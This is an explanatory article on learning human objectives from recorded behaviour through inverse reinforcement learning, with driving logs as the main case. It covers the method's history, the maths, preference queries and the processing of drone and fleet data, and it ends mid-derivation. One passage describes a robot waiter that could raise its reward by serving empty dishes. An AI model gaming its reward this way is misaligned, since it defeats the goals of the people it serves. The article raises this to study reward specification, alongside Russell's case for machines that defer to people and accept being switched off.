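# Learning human objectives from everyday recorded behaviour, with driving logs as the main case

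## What does it mean to learn an objective from recorded behaviour?

Learning an objective from recorded behaviour means working out what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The technical name is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that dates from 1998. Driving is one of its oldest test cases. Self-driving cars share the road with people who have never written down their goals but leave many recordings of how they drive. The proposal is that machines could infer human goals from these recordings, so that engineers don't have to specify every goal or label every example as good or bad. In principle, the same idea applies wherever machines work among people and someone records what those people do.

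### The vocabulary, on one stretch of motorway

A driver comes up behind a slow lorry. Another car is approaching from behind in the overtaking lane. The driver can stay and slow down, or pull out and pass.

The *state* is the situation at one instant, described by whatever matters for the choice, which here includes the driver's speed, the gap to the lorry, and the position and speed of the car in the next lane. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as staying in the lane or pulling out. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the episode to its end, and driving logs can be processed into trajectories. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. "Pull out whenever the next lane is clear for 50 metres" is a crude policy.

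A *reward function* scores states and actions by how desirable they are. Nobody pays the driver anything; the score is a device for writing an objective as a formula. Its usual building blocks are *features*, measured quantities such as progress or closeness to another car, each multiplied by a weight:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, each φ is a feature, and each w is the weight on that feature. The weights determine the trade-offs between features, so a hurried driver and a nervous one may attend to the same features and differ only in their weights.

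One moment's score does not settle the choice, because pulling out brings some trouble now and a clear road later. The value of a policy π is therefore the total reward that it can expect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that each action leads to each next state, the reward and the discount. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

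### Three learning tasks

An example with invented numbers shows how the tasks differ. Suppose passing the lorry would gain the driver 5 metres per second, and closeness to the car in the next lane runs from 0 (nobody near) to 1 (touching). If we ignore the future for simplicity, staying scores zero, and pulling out scores the speed gain times one weight, minus the closeness times another.

*Reinforcement learning* starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well on it. The designer sets the weights, say 1 for speed and 10 for closeness, and the program finds the best actions, usually by trial and error in simulation. Pulling out scores 5 − 2 = 3 at a closeness of 0.2, so the program pulls out, but it scores 5 − 8 = −3 at 0.8, so the program stays. The method has done best where the reward is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026)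 gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that started from that reward and played against themselves came to beat every human player.

*Imitation learning* trains a program to copy recorded behaviour. If a log shows that a driver pulled out at 0.2 and stayed at 0.8, the designer trains the program to do the same. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary prediction and uses no reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing the policy that minimises the average error between its own actions and the recorded ones.

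IRL infers the reward from behaviour. The log is the same, but now the weights are unknown. If the driver always took the higher-scoring option, then pulling out at 0.2 means the closeness weight is less than 25 times the speed weight, and staying at 0.8 means it is more than 6.25 times the speed weight. More choices, at other gaps and speeds, would narrow this range further.

Recorded choices would never completely determine the driver's objective. Doubling both weights changes no decision, and setting both to zero makes every action equally good, so any log is consistent with a driver who cares about nothing. The calculation also assumes that the driver always picks the best option, and a single moment of inattention would violate that assumption. Later methods, including maximum-entropy IRL, assume only that drivers are more likely to pick better options.

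Papers differ on whether imitation learning includes IRL. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classify IRL as imitation learning, since both methods start from a person's example. Rawat and Rust contrast the two because only IRL assumes that the recorded person was pursuing something. Separating them is more helpful for driving, where the question is often whether the extra step of inferring a reward is worthwhile.

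### Why want the reward as well as the behaviour?

The simplest reason to learn an objective from recorded behaviour is that people who drive well cannot write their own objective down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a motorway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They were competent drivers themselves, but admitted they could not confidently assign weights to these factors. Engineers in that position adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

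Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of merging onto a busy motorway. They start with a hand-made reward of plus one for an action that brings two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and minus one for an action that makes them differ more. This reward captures the need to match the speed of traffic but omits the need to merge at a safe distance behind one car and not too close in front of the next, so the designer adds terms and tunes again. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead learns the weights from recorded behaviour. Basic IRL still requires someone to choose the features, and a consideration that nobody thought to measure cannot receive a weight. Abbeel and Ng named automatic feature selection as an open problem.

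The other main reason is that an objective can transfer to new situations. In the earlier example, the driver might be behind a tractor instead of a lorry, so that passing would gain 15 metres per second, with the car in the next lane at a closeness of 0.5. The log has no such case, so a program that has only copied actions has to extrapolate from two lorries. But every pair of weights that fits the log makes pulling out the better choice. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward usually still applies and at most needs extending to the new states.

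Economists make the same argument about public policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. The study instead estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to compute how buyers would behave under tax rates Denmark had never tried.

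Some evidence suggests that inferring the reward also takes less data than copying actions. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells in which a few regions carried hidden rewards. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of example trajectories, while a program that copied the expert's action in each familiar cell needed far more. The test favoured their method somewhat, because the features matched the rewarded regions exactly and the program was given the grid's rules. For real driving, *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists the need for large amounts of data among IRL's difficulties.

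Driving with a reward function requires a way to search for actions that score well, and that search requires a model of how traffic will respond. A designer who wants only a passable copy of ordinary driving, on roads much like the recorded ones, may reasonably skip learning the reward.

### From Russell's proposal to a simulated motorway

In 1998, Russell posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour, its sensory inputs and its physical environment. He had both animals and people in mind, since the objectives of both are hard to specify by hand. Economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for years, an approach they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust trace that approach to work from 1973 and 1987, and show that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics.

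Two years after Russell's proposal, Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is very large and includes the all-zero reward. To choose among these functions, they preferred rewards that made the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. They called this a heuristic, and a person's real objective may not be the one with the widest margin. Of their three algorithms, the one relevant to logs needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, not the complete policy.

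Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving in 2004. Their simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions were steering into each of three lanes and driving along the left or right verge. One of them drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, producing 1,200 samples per style. "Nice" put avoiding collisions first, "nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible, and "middle lane" meant staying in the middle and ignoring other cars. For 30 rounds, the program alternated between estimating weights under which the demonstrator outperformed all the policies found so far and computing the best policy for those weights. A person then chose among the resulting policies.

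The program reproduced all five styles, as far as Abbeel and Ng could judge by eye. The measure of collisions was 0.06 both in the middle-lane demonstration and in another where the driver swerved off the verge to hit cars in the right lane. But the weight on collisions came out at 0.108 for the driver who was aiming at cars and 0.009 for the one who merely failed to avoid them. The program therefore inferred different attitudes to crashing from equal amounts of it. One would hope for this from a method meant to find objectives, but it is only an illustration, since Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights. They proved that the learned policy will do about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own unknown standard, provided that standard is a weighted sum of the chosen features. A policy can meet that guarantee even if the program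 never finds the true reward.

### What counts as a record

Those two-minute drives were demonstrations for a machine to learn from. The driver knew this, picked one style and kept to it. Everyday records, by contrast, come from people who were just going somewhere.

Cameras on drones or roadside buildings film every vehicle on a stretch of motorway at once. Arora and Doshi point to NGSIM, a public collection of trajectories from American roads, as a source for the merging problem, since it contains both the merging cars and the cars that do or don't let them in. Such recordings show interactions well but reveal little about each individual, because each car is in view for only a short distance. Test fleets record logs from cars that carry cameras and other sensors through ordinary traffic. Well-known collections include the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse and nuPlan. These logs cover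 the surrounding traffic only as far as the sensors reach, and a parked van can hide the pedestrian somebody braked for. Customer-owned cars can add a much wider spread of drivers and places, along with steering and pedal movements that roadside cameras can't record.

Location traces are coarser. They show which road a traveller took but not how they changed lanes, so they suit objectives about routes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In computer-use logs, the state is the contents of the screen and the action is a click or keystroke.

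Another way to learn what people want is to ask them. In preference learning, a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The questions can cover events that seldom or never occur in a log, such as two ways of handling a brake failure, but each answer takes someone's time, and the person judges the behaviour without being in traffic. Logs are plentiful, and collecting them does not interrupt the driver. However, a trajectory does not show whether the driver stayed behind the lorry out of caution, because the exit was near, or because the car in the next lane was in a blind spot. The standard definition of IRL, as Arora and Doshi state it, also assumes that the trajectories are perfectly observed, but no road recording meets that assumption.

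*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* makes the optimistic case that rewards for driving are hard to design, while examples of expert driving are easy to get and already reflect the rules and preferences that designers want to encode. It is hard to dispute that the rewards are difficult to design, but the claim about what the examples reflect assumes that the people in the recordings drive according to those rules and preferences.

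### What social collaboration asks of a machine

Sharing a road is a limited form of collaboration. Drivers have different destinations and will never meet, but each does better if the others are predictable and sometimes give way. A machine in the same position has to pursue its own task while predicting what the people around it will do, accommodating them even when this slows it down, and moving in a way they can understand. A car that drifts towards the lane marking and back may be safe by its own calculations but leave the driver behind unable to tell what it will do next.

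Predicting what other road users will do is hard because, as Rahmani and colleagues note, an automated vehicle has no access to their intentions and must infer them from movement, context and traffic rules. It is also hard because other drivers respond to what the vehicle does. If the vehicle pulls out, an approaching driver may ease off or may speed up to close the gap, so a forecast that ignores the vehicle's own move can be wrong. Huang (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that estimating how surrounding vehicles would respond was integral to predicting human trajectories accurately.

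Arora and Doshi sort the applications of IRL by two uses of an inferred reward. A machine can adopt the reward as its own, as a learner driver adopts an instructor's sense of a safe gap, or it can use the reward as a model of another person to predict what that person will do next. Collaboration needs prediction at least as much as adoption. For example, a car that correctly infers that the driver behind is desperate to pass can use this to decide when to move over, without adopting the driver's goal.

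## Why would ordinary records tell a machine what people want?

The case for learning from everyday records runs as follows:

1. People find it hard to write their objectives down.
2. What people choose depends on what they are trying to achieve.
3. Records of their choices already exist in bulk.
4. Machines can therefore estimate people's goals from those records at little extra cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that ordinary records take little extra work to use. Even plentiful records may need a great deal of preparation before a program can learn from them.

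### What a written objective leaves out

Dorsa Sadigh, a robotics researcher at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But people also want a comfortable ride at a reasonable speed, and extremely safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because its programmers had instructed it to avoid moving objects.

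*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that gets a reward of 1 for each dish it serves, with a discount so that it works quickly. This reward gives the robot no reason to avoid tracking dirt across the furniture or knocking over the wine cabinet, and the robot can raise its score by serving empty dishes. A designer easily forgets to rule these things out, because the furniture is normally clean and the cabinet is normally standing.

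Some of what we want from a driver, such as keeping to speed limits and stopping at red lights, is already written in the highway code, and a designer can enter it directly. The trade-offs are harder to specify, and Abbeel and Ng could not confidently weight them. The difficulty of writing down objectives is therefore a good reason to learn the trade-offs from records, but not the rules that are already written.

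### Reading a purpose from behaviour

People infer goals from behaviour all the time. In a podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Stuart Russell gives the example of someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An onlooker sees a person getting cash rather than a sequence of arm movements. The onlooker may be wrong, because the person could be a thief with a secret key sequence or an actor in a film. If the person steps back and repeats this, the onlooker may start to doubt the first explanation, and noticing a camera crew would show that the person is acting. A log of the key presses alone would look the same for the customer and the actor.

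Choices depend on beliefs, abilities and habits as well as goals, and a program that ignores people's mistakes and biases will infer the wrong goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences when people may have false beliefs and biases.

Still, the argument needs only the weaker assumption behind maximum-entropy IRL, that people are more likely to pick better options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express this as the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C:

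P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

Here r is the reward of an option, exp is the exponential function, and β measures how consistently the person picks what is best for them. In the earlier lorry example, pulling out at a closeness of 0.2 scored 3 and staying scored 0. With β at 1, the driver pulls out about 95% of the time, and with β at 0.1, about 57% of the time. With β at 0, the driver chooses at random, and no number of records would reveal a goal. A lower β weakens the link between choices and goals, so more records are needed.

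### Many records, fewer usable ones

Records of human behaviour already exist in bulk. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, write that supervised learning requires people to produce many labelled examples for each task, while IRL can in principle use "any record of human behavior". They mention Facebook's logs, with trillions of data points, as well as YouTube videos, history books and literature. Russell (2017) also refers in his slides to "vast amounts of evidence" about human behaviour, and in the podcast interview he includes novels, since readers learn about people from the choices that characters make.

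Steinhardt and Evans argue that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs curated data, and that most records of everyday behaviour are very hard to use with current techniques. A standard IRL algorithm needs the state at each moment, the action the person took, and a model of how actions change the state.

A log of an expert parking a car records the car's position and angle as the state, and the signals to the steering wheel and brake as the actions. A driving simulator serves as the model, so the program can work out what would have happened if the driver had turned the wheel later, and compare the manoeuvre the driver chose with the ones the driver passed up.

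A video is not already divided into situations and actions. Steinhardt and Evans consider footage of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of the situation, and the film may jump forward in time. The actions can be as slight as a nudge on the controls or a nod to the other pilot. Another program would have to label them, and its labels would depend on further assumptions. Suppose one of the pilots is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow tells us anything about the pilot's values, but labelling it as an ordinary action presupposes that it does. The inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm cannot correct this, because it has no data on the mental process that led to the blow. A history book is even harder to use, since it mixes situations and actions together in prose and comes with no simulator of the events it describes.

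Driving logs are closer to the parking example. A fleet car can record its own driver's steering and braking, and the movement of surrounding cars shows much of what their drivers did with the wheel and pedals. This relatively clean data is one reason driving suits IRL better than most of social life.

Even clean records may be too short. Steinhardt and Evans use economists' distinction between panel data, which follow the same people over time, and repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Most existing data cover many people, each only briefly. If a politician's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Film from a motorway bridge has the same ambiguity. If it shows more overtaking at five o'clock than at three, the same sort of drivers may have become less patient,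 or less patient drivers may have joined the road.

Records can also omit what explains the behaviour. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, describes an agent that fetches a key from one corner of a grid and uses it to open a chest in another. Without a feature for whether the agent was holding the key, a standard algorithm placed reward along the path and missed the connection between key and chest. If a driving log leaves out the fuel level, a program could conclude from a detour to a petrol station that the driver likes side roads.

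Having many records does help in one respect. *Data for IRL* points out that people share many of their values, so other people's records can fill some of the gaps in one person's record. A program can learn from thousands of drivers that people dislike being close to lorries, and then estimate from only a few observations how much a particular driver dislikes it. Russell describes the same two steps, in which a machine forms a general expectation about people and then refines it for each individual.

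### Evidence left behind in a room

People leave some evidence of what they want even when nothing records their behaviour. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already partly arranged the places where they live or work to suit themselves. A robot that sees only the present state of a room can therefore infer something about its occupants' goals.

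The main example is a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase, which stands on the shortest route. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she most likely wants it whole. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

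The algorithm does this by simulating the past. For each candidate reward function, it considers all the ways in which Alice could have behaved and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the room as it now stands:

P(room | reward) = Σ P(history | reward), summed over every history that ends in this room

The algorithm then adjusts the reward until the room's present state is as probable as possible. Features of the room are evidence of what people want when they take effort to produce or maintain. A vase in a busy room stays whole only if people take care, so few reward functions would lead to this room unless they favoured intact vases. A vase gathers dust whatever people want, so the dust is very weak evidence of their preferences. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody must have arranged. On a road, cones around a pothole would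 be evidence of this kind, but leaves in the gutter would not.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in a set of small grid worlds. In one, the robot went round the vase. In another, the robot received no task, but it inferred from two apples already in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and it picked more. The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice was likely to take. An intact vase is evidence of care only if somebody had a fair chance of breaking it, so the algorithm gave almost no weight to keeping this one whole, and the robot broke it on its way to the door.

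Learning from the state of a room is also biased towards leaving things as they are. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour tidiness, even though Alice might want the room tidier. The state of the world is the easiest evidence to collect, but a program needs the most background knowledge to interpret it. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that the program must already know how the world works. For example, it cannot learn from a single view of a room that vases break when people walk into them. In the experiments, the program had a complete model of its world and a set of hand-made features.

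### Russell's version, in which the machine stays unsure

Even a clean log usually leaves a range of possible objectives, such as the closeness weights from 6.25 to 25 in the lorry example (with the speed weight at 1). Suppose a car following this driver's objective comes up behind another lorry, again with 5 metres per second to gain, and the next car is at a closeness of 0.5. Pulling out scores 5 − 4 = 1 if the closeness weight is 8, but 5 − 10 = −5 if it is 20. A program that had settled on 8 would pull out, while one that treated every weight in the range as equally likely would expect a score of about −2.8 and stay behind the lorry.

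In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for designing machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell counts instructions and ratings as behaviour. This is a stronger claim than the argument from records, in which behaviour is a convenient source of evidence alongside instructions and ratings. In his 2017 slides, he describes a reward signal as a human action that provides information about the true reward. On this view, a passenger who says "slow down" or presses the stop button gives the machine the same general kind of evidence as a driver who brakes.

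Uncertainty about what people want gives the machine a reason to defer to them. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie could only book or do nothing, it should book. But it can also ask Harriet. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth 18 on average, because she will refuse the room if it is worth less than nothing to her. Russell and his collaborators proved that a machine in this position will generally prefer to let the person decide, unless it is completely certain what the person would do. The same reasoning gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off.

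The benefit of asking depends on how well Harriet knows what she wants. If she answers wrongly a fraction p of the time, regardless of what the room is worth to her, the value of asking falls to 18 − 26p. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, Robbie does better by booking without asking. Russell told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that people's true preferences could be very hard to reconstruct, and that preferences also change.

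On a motorway, a program seldom has time to ask people what they want, and it cannot ask the driver in the next lane. Being uncertain about their objectives still helps, because it leads the program to favour actions that are acceptable under every objective consistent with the log, such as waiting behind a lorry for a larger gap. It does not help if the program's features leave out what mattered to the recorded driver.

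### Would it be better to ask?

A machine that is going to ask people questions anyway may not need the logs, since a well-chosen question can teach it much more than a log entry. For the driver whose closeness weight lies between 6.25 and 25, a program could ask whether they would pull out with the next car at a closeness of 0.32. Either answer, if accurate, would halve the remaining range. The log contains only the traffic that happened to come along. If the next car is at 0.9 and the driver stays put, the program learns nothing, because it could already predict that from the driver's earlier choices.

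A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. A complete trajectory can provide more, because the person implicitly chose it over every other path. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the answer shows only how they feel about the robot going over the rug. If the person demonstrates a path, a program can also infer that they want to reach the goal and don't want the rug dirty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that a preference between two trajectories generally gives less information per query than a demonstration, but is useful where good demonstrations are hard to give.

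In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) found that, in a driving simulator, one demonstration followed by 10 questions gave as accurate an estimate of the reward as 30 questions alone. However, the drivers and their answers were simulated, and the program that produced the demonstrations was optimising the true reward.

Results with real people were less favourable to demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 participants to train a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each participant trained it once by giving five demonstrations, and once by giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions. They significantly preferred the robot trained partly with questions. Many had struggled to steer the arm. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal, sometimes because the program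 had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose consistently (a high β), and less informative when their choices were noisy. An erratic person choosing among all possible paths will often pick one that reveals little about any goal, whereas a designer can limit a comparison to two paths that differ in a revealing way. Most adults have far more practice at driving than those participants had at steering a robot arm, so their driving is probably fairly consistent. But drivers in traffic are not trying to teach anyone anything, so results from deliberate demonstrations probably overstate how much can be learned from the same amount of logged driving.

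A log also doesn't record which options the person had, whereas in a comparison the designer knows exactly which two paths the person saw. Jeon and colleagues point out that a program learning from a log has to assume a set of alternatives, and that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward. A driver who stayed behind the lorry may have preferred to stay, or may have been towing a caravan that made overtaking impossible.

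Some researchers consider comparisons the better source overall. In the comments on *Data for IRL*, a reader named Erik is quite sceptical of IRL as a way to align AI with human values, partly because people plan badly and know less than the AI might. He expects that other kinds of feedback, such as preference comparisons, "will be better". He does not argue this in detail, and he knows of no standard reference comparing the two methods and when to use each.

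Driving gives a more specific reason to agree with him. Bıyık and colleagues cite research from 2017 suggesting that people want their self-driving cars to be more timid than they are themselves. If so, a car that learned its owner's objective perfectly from the owner's own driving would be too bold for the owner. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) helps explain this by distinguishing demonstrations, which reflect the reward of the person driving, from comparisons between two drivers, which reflect the reward of the person judging them. The judge could be a passenger, or a cyclist sharing the road with the car.

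Comparisons also have weaknesses. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that more than one reward can generally explain a person's feedback, just as with behaviour. Some questions are also impossible to answer, and Bıyık and colleagues give the example of whether someone would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their robot-arm study, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Above all, comparisons are of little use for predicting a stranger in the next lane. The car can't question that driver, and it needs to predict what the driver will do, which may differ from what the driver would say they prefer.

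There is a good case for using both demonstrations and questions to learn a machine's own objective. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, within their model, a program gains the most information by using passively collected demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards, because it can then aim the questions at whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. Under their stopping rule, the program stops asking when even the best remaining question would burden the person more than the answer is worth.

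## How is a reward function computed from a driving log?

IRL needs states, actions and alternatives, which a raw recording doesn't directly provide. Film of a motorway consists of pixels, and a fleet car's log consists of sensor readings, so software first has to find the vehicles, place them on a map and calculate their movements. A designer then has to choose the features and a way to generate alternatives before a program can fit the weights. Mistakes in the earlier steps carry through to the weights, where they look like drivers' preferences.

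### Finding and following the vehicles

Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe in *The highD Dataset* how they turned drone footage of German motorways into trajectories. The drone hovered beside the road and filmed about 420 metres of it at 25 frames per second, with each pixel covering about 10 by 10 centimetres. The drone drifted a little, so software aligned each frame's background with the first frame's. A neural network then marked each pixel as vehicle or background, and the software drew a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels.

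The network examined each frame separately, so another program linked the boxes that belonged to the same car. It matched boxes in neighbouring frames by distance and discarded any without a plausible match. When a road sign briefly hid a car, the program predicted the car's movement until it reappeared. This produced trajectories for 110,000 vehicles, which were in view for a median of 13.6 seconds.

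Tracking errors can add behaviour to the log that never happened. If the program swaps the labels of two cars travelling side by side, the log will contain two lane changes that nobody made. Krajewski and colleagues note that the raw trajectories in NGSIM, the American collection filmed from tall buildings, contain false collisions and physically impossible speeds. If a program treated these collisions as real, the reward functions it computed for some drivers would include little or no penalty for crashing.

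### Placing the vehicles on a map

A position in an image must be converted into a position on the road, measured along and across the lanes. Krajewski and colleagues marked the lanes, signs and speed limits by hand, which took little effort because the drone filmed only six locations. *The inD Dataset* (2019), a similar collection from German junctions, set a target of position errors below 0.1 metres. It also required a precise record of the road layout and local traffic rules, because behaviour depends strongly on both.

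Converting pixels to road positions also adds errors. *SevDiff* (2026) examined 1,041 vehicle tracks from drone footage of an expressway in Nanjing and found heavy noise in the sideways measurements of 74.4% of them, consistent with conversion error. Lanes on the Los Angeles motorway in NGSIM are only 3.66 metres wide, so a sideways error of half a metre can make a car in the middle of its lane appear to be edging towards the next one.

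Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in their own data in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* They filmed robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter and checked a sample of the distances travelled against landmarks by hand. From these errors, they calculated that the measured gap between two cars would typically be off by about 1.5 metres. At 10 metres per second, that is 0.15 seconds of following distance, which is small for a driver who keeps two seconds back but large for one who follows closely.

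Gaps in the map can be worse than errors in position. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-signal states in Waymo's raw data were unknown or missing. If the signal state is missing, a driver who waited at a red light seems to have stopped for no reason, and a program could infer that this driver cares little about progress.

### Reconstructing states and actions

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the whole process to NGSIM data from the Los Angeles motorway. The state consists of the positions, directions and speeds of the driver's car and the cars around it, and the actions are changes in speed and steering. The program calculates speed from successive positions and acceleration from successive speeds.

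Each of these calculations magnifies the error. NGSIM records ten positions per second. If one position is 10 centimetres too far forward, the calculated speed is 1 metre per second too high just before that point and 1 metre per second too low just after it. The acceleration at that instant is then wrong by 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. *NOVA* (2026) reports that the raw data contain noise of this size and that it hides any useful signal about how drivers follow one another.

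Some smoothing is therefore unavoidable. Huang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the jittery positions in a two-second window that moved along each trajectory. But smoothing can remove real behaviour along with the noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that Waymo's processing, which estimates each position from both earlier and later frames, suppresses sudden braking, delays in moving off at signals, and wobbles during lane changes. They compared the robotaxis in Waymo's data with those they had filmed, and found fewer short following distances and abrupt decelerations in Waymo's data. They caution that the two datasets also came from different years and cities, so smoothing may explain only part of the difference. If smoothing makes hard braking look gentle, the reward function computed from the log will probably overstate how much the driver cares about comfort.

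The right amount of smoothing depends on how the data will be used. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) found that smoothing cut the median change in a vehicle's heading between frames from roughly 1 degree to 0.03 degrees and hardly changed the distances travelled. The paper suggests that smoothing should help predictions over short periods but may harm longer ones, because a small bias in the starting position can grow.

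### Choosing the features

Huang and colleagues used eight features:

- speed;
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the forward acceleration changes), as measures of discomfort;
- closeness to the car in front and closeness to the car behind;
- whether the car collides with anything;
- how much braking the driver forces on others.

Their measure of closeness to the car in front is exp(−h), where h is the number of seconds the driver would take to reach that car's present position. It is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two, so it rises steeply as the gap shrinks. They summed each feature over the trajectory and divided the sum by its largest value in the data, so that every feature ran from 0 to 1. They fixed the weight on collisions at −10 instead of learning it, because this gave a more accurate model.

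A missing feature also distorts the weights on the other features. If drivers keep away from lorries because of the spray, but the designer measures only the distance to the nearest vehicle, the program will predict that they leave more room around small cars than they do.

A neural network can replace the weighted sum and build its own combinations of measurements. *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) used this approach to predict the paths of off-road vehicles. But a network can only combine what the log contains, and its thousands of internal numbers are much harder to interpret than eight weights. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of people's travel decisions in which researchers tried to recover the interpretability by training a neural network, fitting a simple choice model to the network's behaviour, and taking the preferences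 from the simple model.

### Generating what the driver could have done

A log contains only the trajectory the driver took in each situation, so the program has to construct the alternatives. Huang and colleagues assumed that a driver plans about five seconds ahead, choosing a lane and a speed. For each situation, they generated smooth paths that ended in the current lane or the lane to its left or right. The final speeds ranged from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, in steps of 1. This gives 11 speeds in up to three lanes, or at most 33 alternatives.

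The program also needs an estimate of how other drivers would have responded. In the simulation that Huang and colleagues built, nearby cars repeat their recorded movements until the alternative path leaves one of them too small a gap. A standard car-following formula then brakes that car, and any cars behind it brake if necessary. Simulated drivers never change lanes to make room. If real drivers often would, the simulation exaggerates the trouble that pulling out causes, which distorts the program's estimate of what the recorded driver was willing to impose on others.

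The generated paths also have to be comparable with the recorded one. The recorded trajectories were jerkier than any of the smooth generated ones, so a reward function fitted to them would have given jerky driving a higher reward, as if drivers preferred it. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each recorded trajectory with a smooth curve that had the same start and end. This solved the problem but discarded any real information about how abruptly each person drove.

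### The maximum-entropy formula

The program now has a total for each feature along every trajectory, both recorded and generated. If f(τ) is the list of totals along trajectory τ and w is the list of weights, the trajectory's reward is w·f(τ), the sum of each total times its weight. Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced in 2008, selects probabilities P(τ) that reproduce the average feature totals in the log, f̄, with as few other assumptions as possible.

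Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

Among all the probabilities that match the observed averages, the method picks those with the highest entropy. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the data. The standard way to maximise a quantity under constraints is to add each constraint to it with a multiplier:

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + w·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + μ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

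The last constraint makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any P(τ) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

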